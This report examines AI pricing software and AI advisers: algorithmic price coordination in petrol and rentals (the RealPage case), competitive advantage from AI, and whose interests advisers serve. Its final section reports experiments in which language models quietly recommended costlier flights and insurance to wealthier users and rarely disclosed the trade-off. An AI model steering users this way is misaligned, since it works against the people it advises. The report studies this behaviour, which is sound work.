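Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after petrol stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. In an August 2020 draft of their paper, they estimated an average increase of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both of two competing stations adopted. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre, a 28% increase would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

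If the software had simply helped stations respond to demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Harrington's model does not fit the result well, because it predicts no increase in the average price. Pooled data or algorithms that learned not to undercut each other would explain it better. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they could not tell whether two competing stations used the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in their summary of the study, discuss the possibility that clients collude through their software supplier.

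### Apartment rents in the United States

The supplier is easier to identify in the American rental market. RealPage bought a competing pricing product in 2017 and has more than 80% of the market for rental pricing software, according to a presentation by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). Their study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), combines records of which management companies adopted pricing software with each building's rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019.

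The software made rents more responsive to the market, so landlords who used it charged less in downturns and more in recoveries. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* found that they also cut rents faster than other landlords in downturns. This is an efficiency gain, since a lower rent can fill a flat that would otherwise stand empty. But during recoveries, places where more landlords used the software had higher rents and lower occupancy.

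One would expect more responsive rents both from better information and from Harrington's model. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose between buildings, then compared different assumptions about how landlords set rents. The data best fitted the assumption that landlords who used the same software maximised their joint profit, as a cartel would. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year.

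The White House's economists produced a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). They put the cost of coordination at $70 a month for each flat in buildings that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to the NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. They left out any gains from more responsive pricing, so their estimate does not measure the software's total effect on rents.

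Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe. Better information may also change the rents landlords charge, even if each maximises only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes a method for separating the effect of information from that of coordination.

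### When does sharing data do harm?

Whether shared data does harm overall may depend on who designs the algorithm. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) models changes in demand that affect sellers differently. For example, a new office might make the apartment building next to it more popular. If sellers share data, the algorithm can also raise the rent in a competing building across town.

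Sharing makes prices react more to each seller's own demand and to its rivals' demand, so prices move together more closely. These effects are stronger when one developer designs the algorithm for everyone than when each seller designs its own. Buyers lose in both cases, but more with a common developer.

Sharing data raises the combined gains of buyers and sellers if the sellers design their own algorithms, but lowers them if a common developer does. The case for restricting data sharing is therefore stronger when the sellers also share a developer, though a government that cares mainly about buyers might want to restrict it in both cases.

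### The case against RealPage

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The US Justice Department and several states also sued in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the accusations and the settlement.

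RealPage's main product, AI Revenue Management, uses one model to predict whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat and two others to predict whether a current tenant will renew. It combines these predictions with data about the building to recommend a rent. The data included competitors' signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, often taken directly from the software they used to run their buildings.

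According to the complaint, the product also had rules that favoured higher rents. It used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, but enforced only the floor. Landlords could have the software accept recommendations automatically, and they discussed pricing strategies at meetings run by RealPage. The government also accused RealPage of using its store of private data to monopolise the market for such software.

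RealPage denied helping landlords collude. It said that landlords always had "100% discretion" to reject a recommendation and that the software could recommend a lower rent as well as a higher one (quoted in Patterson Belknap, *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). Its lawyer also argued that private data lowered rents because tenants typically pay less than the advertised price (Rico, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, 2025).

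This last argument has some merit. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat for $2,000 a month but privately offers one month free. Over a year, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. A competitor who sees only the advertisement may set its own rent too high. Private data can correct that mistake, but landlords might use the data for more than correcting mistakes when the same software advises their competitors.

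The freedom to reject recommendations mattered in the renters' case. American courts treat a straightforward agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, but the judge applied the "rule of reason", under which plaintiffs have to show that the conduct harmed competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge did so because the landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, had not handed over their pricing completely and had no way to enforce the alleged conspiracy, and because the technology was new. Rivals who use the same adviser may therefore be harder to challenge in court than rivals who let the same software set their prices, even if most of them follow the advice.

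### What the settlement changed

In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the department no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. An outside monitor will check compliance for at least the first three years.

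When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only public information and the landlord's own private data. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, the software can fill the gap with data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.

The rules for training the models are looser. RealPage can use competitors' private data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. It can train only one of its three current models on actual rents, the one that predicts how tenants will respond to a renewal offer. The current models can distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and new ones cannot distinguish between any areas within the country.

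Under the settlement, if a recommendation can exceed the ceiling by 5%, it must also be able to fall 5% below the floor, and each landlord must choose that percentage for itself. RealPage also cannot require landlords to accept recommendations or reward them for doing so.

Together, these limits should stop the software from basing advice on how many flats a competitor has empty today. But competing landlords can still use the same algorithm, so rents may continue to react more strongly to demand than if each landlord had its own. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group favouring tougher antitrust enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem.

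The government has also pursued the landlords. A *Final Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars Greystar, the country's largest landlord, from agreeing with competitors to use a particular pricing product. Greystar can still use RealPage's software if the software complies with RealPage's own settlement. In September 2026, the Justice Department proposed similar terms for another property manager, Pinnacle, in a second *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

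In the renters' case, the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million on 15 October 2026. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to a notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025. Before legal fees are deducted, the total is less than a third of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of the cost to renters in one year, and less than a tenth of the White House's estimate.

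North Carolina's own suit continued after the federal settlement, WSOC-TV reported in *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Four other states and Washington, D.C., can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but they can't seek damages for their residents, according to Koenig (2026) in *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

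### California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. Using one is not illegal in itself. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* explains that the law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to follow its recommendations.

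The law covers public as well as private data, but it does not define coercion, as A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out. If a developer threatened to cut off clients who ignored its advice, as in Harrington and Ortner's model, a court would have to decide whether the threat was coercion.

AB 325 also lets plaintiffs start a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, though they must still plausibly allege an agreement. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation and added civil penalties of up to $1 million.

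In June 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action under California's antitrust law against petrol sellers including Walmart, Marathon and BP, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). They accuse the sellers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to Kalibrate, a software company, Law360 reported in *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices*. If the accusation is true, the software was closer to a shared delegate than to an adviser.

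New York's law applies only to housing. One part bans helping landlords agree not to compete, including by running or licensing software for this purpose. Another bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage challenged the second ban in November 2025, arguing that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

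On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing the ban against landlords. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge found the ban too broad because it did not distinguish between public and private data. As written, the ban could stop a landlord from following a consultant who had used software to analyse advertised rents. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026), the judge called the decision a "close call" and treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the government can restrict if the restriction reasonably fits its aim.

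The decision is not final, because the attorney general asked the judge to reconsider it, a request RealPage opposed in late October (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The ban on helping landlords to collude remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the blocked part. New Jersey's new law, which takes effect in July 2027, focuses on competitors' private data, so it may be harder to challenge on the same grounds.

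### Which rules reach which route?

The table compares the main rules by their wording. Courts have yet to test much of it.

| Rule | Adviser pools private data | One developer designs for rivals without pooling data | Separate algorithms learn not to undercut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal antitrust law | Yes, with proof of an agreement | Only with proof of an agreement | No, unless there is an agreement |
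| RealPage settlement | Yes, but only for RealPage | Partly, through limits on the software's features | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, with an agreement or coercion | Only if the algorithm uses competitors' public data, and with an agreement or coercion | No |
| New York's ban on landlords (partly blocked) | Yes | Possibly, if the software uses competitors' public data | No |

The rules are strongest against pooled private data, which leaves records that investigators can find, and weaker against rivals using an algorithm of the same design. In Harrington's model, the developer needs to track demand but not competitors' prices. An algorithm that followed only job figures and the season could raise industry profit without using competitor data, so it would fall outside California's definition.

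General chatbots raise a similar problem. If two shopkeepers separately ask the same model what to charge, its answers may push their prices in the same direction. They would not have broken California's law unless they had agreed to rely on the model or one had coerced the other.

Pricing algorithms that learn separately are the hardest for antitrust law to address. Federal law generally does not punish competitors for charging similar prices without an agreement, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains. Two petrol chains could each train their own software on their own sales, and both programs could learn that price cuts are unprofitable. Drivers would pay more, but a court might find no shared data, common developer or agreement.

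## Can a firm gain a lasting advantage from advice that its rivals can also buy?

A firm is unlikely to keep an advantage that comes only from advice its rivals can also buy. In chess, where very strong engines have long been cheap or free, skill at working with engines affected who won, but having a better engine made no detectable difference. Large firms use AI more than small ones and seem to gain more from it, although most firms in a large survey had noticed no effect on their productivity by the start of 2026.

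### Resources that everyone can buy

According to the resource-based view, a theory closely associated with strategy professor Jay Barney, a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage over its rivals only if it is valuable, rare, and hard to copy or replace. A good oven is valuable to a bakery but gives it no lasting advantage, because the bakery across the street can buy the same one.

Barney and Martin Reeves of the Boston Consulting Group have applied the theory to generative AI. They expect that all surviving companies in the affected industries will soon use it, and that it will then be more likely to remove an advantage than to give one. For example, a law firm known for checking contracts quickly loses that distinction when every firm can check them in minutes. The University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* reports their comparison of AI with steam engines,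 electric motors and personal computers. These greatly raised productivity, but few gave their users a lasting advantage, because almost every business had to adopt them.

Barney and Reeves allow one exception. A firm that already has an advantage its rivals cannot reproduce with AI may use AI to get more out of that advantage. Mamede (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, discusses software that predicts when a factory's machines will fail. Some pilot projects reported cuts in maintenance costs of up to 38%, but the software needs complementary assets: sensors, records of past failures, and staff who act on its warnings. A rival that buys the same software may still need years to collect similar records.

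A firm can also gain an advantage by getting a model before its rivals do. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. That advantage ends when rivals get the same model, unless the firm has used the time to gain something they cannot buy, such as customers who rarely switch banks.

### Chess as a test case

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed the same 112 chess players in three formats, across 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, the players had no help. In "centaur" chess, they could consult an engine at any time but chose each move themselves, so the engine was an adviser. In engine chess, the engine played alone as a delegate, and the person only selected it and adjusted its settings.

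| Format | Games drawn | What predicted the result |
|---|---:|---|
| Conventional | 39% | Chess rating |
| Centaur | 54% | Earlier results in centaur chess |
| Engine | 77% | Earlier results in engine chess |

In conventional games, a player whose rating was one standard deviation higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In the other formats, chess skill hardly mattered because the engines were so much stronger than the players.

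The strength of the engine had no detectable effect either, as Barney's argument would predict. Stockfish, one of the best engines, is free, and commercial ones cost about $60. Even a breakthrough gave only a brief lead. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used neural networks to beat Stockfish in laboratory tests, but an open-source engine based on the same idea appeared within months. The open-source engine won the engine championship in 2019, and Stockfish won the title back in 2020 after adding a neural network.

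But some people still did consistently better than others. Krakowski and colleagues used a player's earlier results in the same format to measure skill with engines. Players one standard deviation above average were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and 8.4 points less likely to lose an engine game. In centaur games, this skill was unrelated to chess skill, and there was weak evidence that better chess players were worse at engine chess. Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds the researchers could trace, ten had studied computing and half had no official chess rating.

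Past results predict later ones, which is not very surprising, and nobody has explained exactly what these players do well. Their success might partly reflect things that money can buy, such as faster computers. However, players who had used a wider variety of engines lost fewer centaur games, which suggests that knowing the tools helps. The result for engine chess is less certain because it comes from only 122 games. Engines have also improved since 2017, so people may now have less to add.

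Expertise in a field should keep more of its value in business than in chess, which has fixed rules and one clear aim. A business has to choose its aims and often lacks the data to predict what will work. Krakowski and colleagues give the example of perfumers, who still work alongside data scientists because software cannot smell a fragrance or judge the emotions it will evoke.

An adviser can also improve its users' own skills. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Training with AI* used more than 500,000 games to examine the spread of home chess computers in the 1970s and 1980s. The computers helped people improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. But people who trained with them did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes. Practice with an AI may therefore help a newcomer catch up on technique, but experienced rivals may still be better at dealing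 with people.

### Can the seller of the advice pull ahead?

Advice that everyone can buy may still give its developer a lasting advantage. If an AI legal adviser attracts more users than its competitors, its developer receives more questions and corrections that reveal the adviser's mistakes. Fixing those mistakes attracts still more users. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) lists this data feedback loop among the forces that could leave one or a few developers in control of the market. Others include the high fixed cost of training a model, which a large seller can spread over more customers, and users' reluctance to switch.

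The loop has limits. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main reason models improve, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a developer with less data can catch up if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before. Suppose an adviser's error rate halves whenever its developer has four times as many cases to learn from. If it is wrong 10% of the time with 100 cases, it is wrong 5% of the time with 400, 1% with 10,000 and 0.5% with 40,000. A developer with four times its rival's data therefore leads by five percentage points when the rival has 100 cases, but by only half a point when the rival has 10,000. The loop should therefore be strongest in fields where cases are rare, because nobody there collects enough data for the lead to shrink much.

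Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, which does not depend on users. A developer with the best internal model can use it to program and do research for the next one. The developer may then pull further ahead with each generation, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

Neither loop seems to have shut out competition so far, since new developers are succeeding and the leaders change often. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that between January 2024 and April 2026 the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47 and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of companies offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight, and they typically held that position for only a few months.

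Korinek and Vipra revised their account as competition grew. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an early version, warned that the market could become extremely concentrated. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4.

These figures mainly concern quality and price, and a developer can lose its lead in both without losing its customers. In late 2024, OpenAI was still far ahead in users and revenue, although competing models were nearly as good. The OECD could not settle this point because market-share data are hard to obtain. A loop driven by AI research could also take effect after years of healthy competition.

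The companies that supply developers face less competition. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. Some cloud companies also develop their own models, which gives them a reason to favour those over their customers' models.

### Do large firms gain more than small ones?

Small firms can rent the same models as large firms but are less likely to use them. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found this pattern across 15 OECD countries, and differences between industries did not explain it. Education, computing skills and earlier investment in digital technology all appeared to matter. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) adds that adoption depends on a firm's size rather than its productivity, so an efficient small firm may still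 be slow to adopt AI.

Large firms may also gain more once they adopt AI. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. Because productive firms may adopt AI sooner, the researchers used adoption among similar American firms to predict adoption by European ones. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4% on average, with most of the gains in medium and large firms. This method works only if American adoption is linked to European productivity through AI alone, but industries that took up AI early may have been installing other new technology at the same time.

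Differences in what firms buy may help explain why size matters. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs. Small firms that invested in AI spent slightly more per employee than large ones, but mainly on subscriptions. Large firms also paid for hardware and for adapting the tools to their own needs.

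Suppose a subscription costs $300 per employee and saves $500, so firms of any size gain $200 per employee. Adapting the tool to the firm's own records saves another $400 per employee but costs a fixed $200,000. A firm with 2,000 employees gains a further $600,000 from the adaptation, while one with 50 employees would lose $180,000. The adaptation breaks even at 500 employees. Cheaper subscriptions help both firms but do not change this calculation. The small firm's best hope is a specialised adviser whose developer does the adaptation once and sells it to hundreds of similar firms.

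AI can also reduce the advantage of size. A company of two people that can get its contracts drafted and its software written cheaply may be able to enter a market that used to require ten people. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a think tank's review that argues against mandatory data sharing, concludes that AI lowers the scale firms need in many markets. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, more cautiously suggests that generative AI creates openings for small firms but also advantages for firms that were already more capable. It found no significant link between using older, non-generative AI and market power.

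So far, the effects of AI are probably too small to reshape most industries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey drew nearly 6,000 responses from executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but this may be partly because successful firms can more easily afford to use it broadly. These studies cover business AI in general, so they do not isolate the effect of advisers.

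### More code, but not much more software

A large gain on one task may add little to what a firm sells. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The oldest tools suggest code as the programmer types, much like an adviser, while the newest are delegates that complete whole tasks.

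Developers who used every generation of the tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, since somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, while at a high value one could easily replace the other. If code (C) and human work (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

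Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without adding human work raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights the gain has a ceiling until people work faster or AI takes over their part too.

Finding users is another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, and a larger share of them attracted almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Either way, a company that already has millions of users can show them a new product immediately, but a newcomer with the same coding tools cannot.

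The study does not cover most software that companies write for their own use. It also covers a period of rapid change. Tools that can review code reliably would ease the first bottleneck but not the second.

### Who keeps the gain?

Suppose an accounting firm spends $100 to prepare a tax return, and competition keeps the price at $100. An AI adviser that costs $5 per return reduces the firm's other costs to $60. If only one firm has the adviser, it earns an extra $35 on each return. Once all its rivals have it, competition pushes the price down to $65, and customers save $35 per return.

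If only one developer sold such an adviser, it could raise its fee to nearly $40, and customers would get much less. A firm whose private records saved it another $10 per return could charge the same $65 as its rivals and keep the $10. But if the saving depended on a few employees who used the adviser unusually well, they could demand higher pay. Their skill would belong to them, as it did to the players in chess, and they could take it to a rival.

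Each outcome would leave different evidence:

| Who keeps most of the gain | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Customers | Prices fall about as much as costs, or quality rises at the same price |
| Firms that use the adviser | Some firms keep higher profit margins after rivals adopt it too |
| Developers | Fees rise well above the cost of running the model |
| Skilled employees | Pay rises for people who use AI well, while firms' margins do not |

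Developers do not seem to have kept most of the gain so far. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and the OECD's price index has continued to fall since. AI bills are rising, but largely because of heavier use. However, *Competition in the age of AI* finds that profit markups grew faster where there was more AI patenting, particularly in information technology, where AI is often the product.

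Some evidence suggests that employees benefit. The Bank for International Settlements paper found that firms using AI paid higher wages, though this could be partly because they employ more skilled workers.

The evidence that customers benefit is indirect. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives believed AI had raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the effect on revenue per worker was only about 0.4% to 0.8%, depending on the industry. The researchers think some of the revenue has yet to arrive and does not yet reflect some improvements in quality. If firms improved their services without charging more, or cut their prices, customers received the difference. The executives may also have overestimated what AI did for them. Customers benefit only if firms compete, which shared pricing software can prevent.

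Researchers could test whether an advantage lasts by following firms that adopted the same adviser at different times. If an early adopter's profit margin returned to normal once its rivals had adopted the adviser too, its advantage was temporary. If the margin stayed high, comparing the firms' data, staff and customers could show what the rivals had been unable to buy.

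## Whose interests does an AI adviser serve?

An AI adviser can work against its user even when nobody has paid for this or ordered it. In tests of 13 models, eight recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor users who made the same request. Advertising adds a commercial motive, and by late 2026 both ChatGPT and Google's AI search carried ads. OpenAI says ads do not change ChatGPT's answers, but users have no easy way to check.

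### What the user cannot see

An adviser can tell a customer much of what a seller knows, but it also creates an information asymmetry between the customer and itself. Suppose someone asks for a health insurance plan and the adviser suggests five out of 200. The customer can compare those five but cannot see the other 195, or tell whether the adviser left one out because it covers too little or because its insurer pays no commission.

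A biased recommendation can cost the user far more than it earns the adviser's maker. Suppose two plans suit the user equally well, one costs $250 a month and the other $350, and the maker earns a 3% commission. Over a year, recommending the more expensive plan earns the maker an extra $36 and costs the user an extra $1,200. The user would gladly pay $36 to remove the temptation. But a dishonest developer can promise honesty as easily as an honest one, and users who cannot tell them apart will not pay extra for honesty. Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars, where buyers will not pay more for quality they cannot recognise.

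Advertising, commissions and a platform's preference for its own goods steer users deliberately, because somebody decided to profit from the recommendation. A model can also steer users through habits it learned in training, which nobody chose or designed for profit. Sellers can also influence advisers they do not own. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* describes a French start-up with 90 rules for writing web content that chatbots will pick up. Such efforts can work. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted AI shoppers' choices by large and predictable amounts.

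### Dearer options for wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) provides the most thorough evidence of AI advisers steering users without being instructed to. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues at Cisco's Foundation AI group and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 experiments on 13 general models. They call the systems agents, but each one only recommended five options, so this report treats them as advisers.

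The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five traits had two levels, such as high net worth or financial trouble, and the 32 users covered every combination. Each Alex asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The adviser searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options. Depending on the experiment, it could also look up the user's profile or read some or all of ten emails, or it had no access to personal information.

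Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with reliable data. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users than for poor ones when the adviser could look up the whole profile.

| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctorate, per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | no reliable data |
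| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Most of the price gap between wealthy and poor users came from steering wealthy users towards more expensive options. Compared with advice given without any personal information, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more on average and poor users' flights $51 less. Insurance cost wealthy users $172 more and poor users $14 less, though the $14 difference may be due to chance.

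A gap like this does not prove disloyalty. A wealthy user may well want the direct flight or the plan with the lower deductible, and a human travel agent who knew the client would probably suggest it. The gap is harder to excuse when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who asked for this and $128 to poor ones. Each figure averages five suggestions, so even a perfect answer would average more than the cheapest ticket, which was $91, but it would be the same for everyone. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

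Setting a spending limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. When users set a limit of $200, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A limit is useful where prices are fixed, but it can backfire in a negotiation because AI buyers tend to reveal their budgets.

Blocking the user's financial information was the only privacy setting that closed most of the gap. It brought every model's gap on flights to within $17 of zero. Blocking information about employment, health, life events or neighbourhood left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when the researchers blocked information about the user's job. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the job details had been diluting a stronger signal from the user's finances.

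Hiding the entire profile did not solve the problem if the adviser could read the user's email. With access to the full inbox of ten emails, the gap on flights averaged about a third of its size with the profile. The gap was often larger when the adviser could open only two emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 with all ten emails and $248 with two. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, and it opened the two financial emails first in 97% of its two-email trials. Users who limit access to protect their privacy may therefore give the adviser a clearer signal of their wealth than they would by granting full access.

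The experiment had no real users, and its rich and poor Alexes were extremes, which probably exaggerates the effect. Each conversation was a single request under neutral instructions, so a developer who told the adviser to ignore wealth might get better results. The researchers discarded five of the 39 combinations of model and category because the models invented too many options or prices. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Still, the effect appeared in models from four developers, and the models tended to recommend more expensive options to the same fictional people, so switching to another developer's model may not help much.

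Two other papers found similar effects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that hints that a user might like expensive options could push models to extreme estimates of what the user would pay. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier test of sponsored recommendations on the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo, varying both the commission a website earned and the user's wealth. Over 1,200 trials, wealth had a large effect and the commission had almost none. If that holds for newer models, much of the steering would remain even if a developer gave up commissions, the obvious motive for it. The user's gender also matters, as the different salary targets for men and women showed.

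### How the assistants earned money in 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads appear on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, labelled "sponsored" and separate from the answer. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. It does not show ads near discussions of health or politics, and advertisers cannot read the chats.

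Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October ChatGPT ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI had also begun to test business-sponsored agents. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August. By then, most campaigns used per-click bids or bids optimised for outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI earns more when ads lead people to act.

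Google has moved ads closer to its AI's advice. In *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google announced tests of "Highlighted Answers", paid entries within AI Mode's own list of recommendations. Each is labelled "sponsored" and comes with an explanation that Google's Gemini model writes and Google calls independent. For shopping ads, a separate format, Gemini writes a custom text on why the advertiser's product may be the right choice. It is hard to see how Gemini's explanations can be independent when it also writes advertising copy. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, Google also says that people click sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. The ads may be just as relevant as the unpaid items, or many people may overlook the label.

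Ads can also make some answers more profitable than others. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green. The AI's answer suggests vacuuming, so Google can show an ad for pool vacuums. Nothing suggests that Google chooses its answers to sell ads, but a company could do so without letting advertisers change the text. Google keeps ads out of AI Overviews about finance and health care, where steering users toward profitable answers could do the most damage.

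The Straits Times reports that Microsoft has run ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023. Google's Gemini app had no ads in spring 2026, but an executive said the company was open to them, according to Android Central's *Google flips the script, reportedly considers putting ads in Gemini app* (2026).

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and earn its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts. It argued that even ads outside the answer reward a developer for keeping people in conversation, when the most useful answer may be a short one. The argument is sound, though it also helps Anthropic sell a competing product, and Anthropic did not rule out changing the policy later. Claude Opus 4.8 still showed steering by wealth despite the lack of ads, with the largest overall effect of any model that Priyanshu and colleagues tested.

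### Agents that the user controls

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish intermediaries that represent one side, as a lawyer does, from those that go between two sides and may have interests of their own, as a matchmaker does. They class today's big internet platforms as self-interested intermediaries of the second kind. They expect "platform agents" to be worse, because an agent that handles someone's email, shopping and news knows that person far better than a search engine does. Such an agent could favour the platform's own products, and the user would find it hard to leave because a new agent would have to learn everything again.

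Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could compare offers across platforms or combine several social media feeds. The paper is mainly about delegates, but its argument applies to any adviser that searches on someone's behalf. They call for capable open models and affordable computing that no platform owns, including publicly funded options. They also want common technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

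Platforms are already trying to shut out AI agents that act for users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes terms of service that ban automated access and software that blocks it. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, an early ruling pointed towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as the user. The paper proposes the opposite presumption, that authorised agents may do whatever their users may do on a site. Agents would have to identify themselves, and a platform could restrict them only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive measure that works. Automated visitors can cause such harm, for example by overloading a site.

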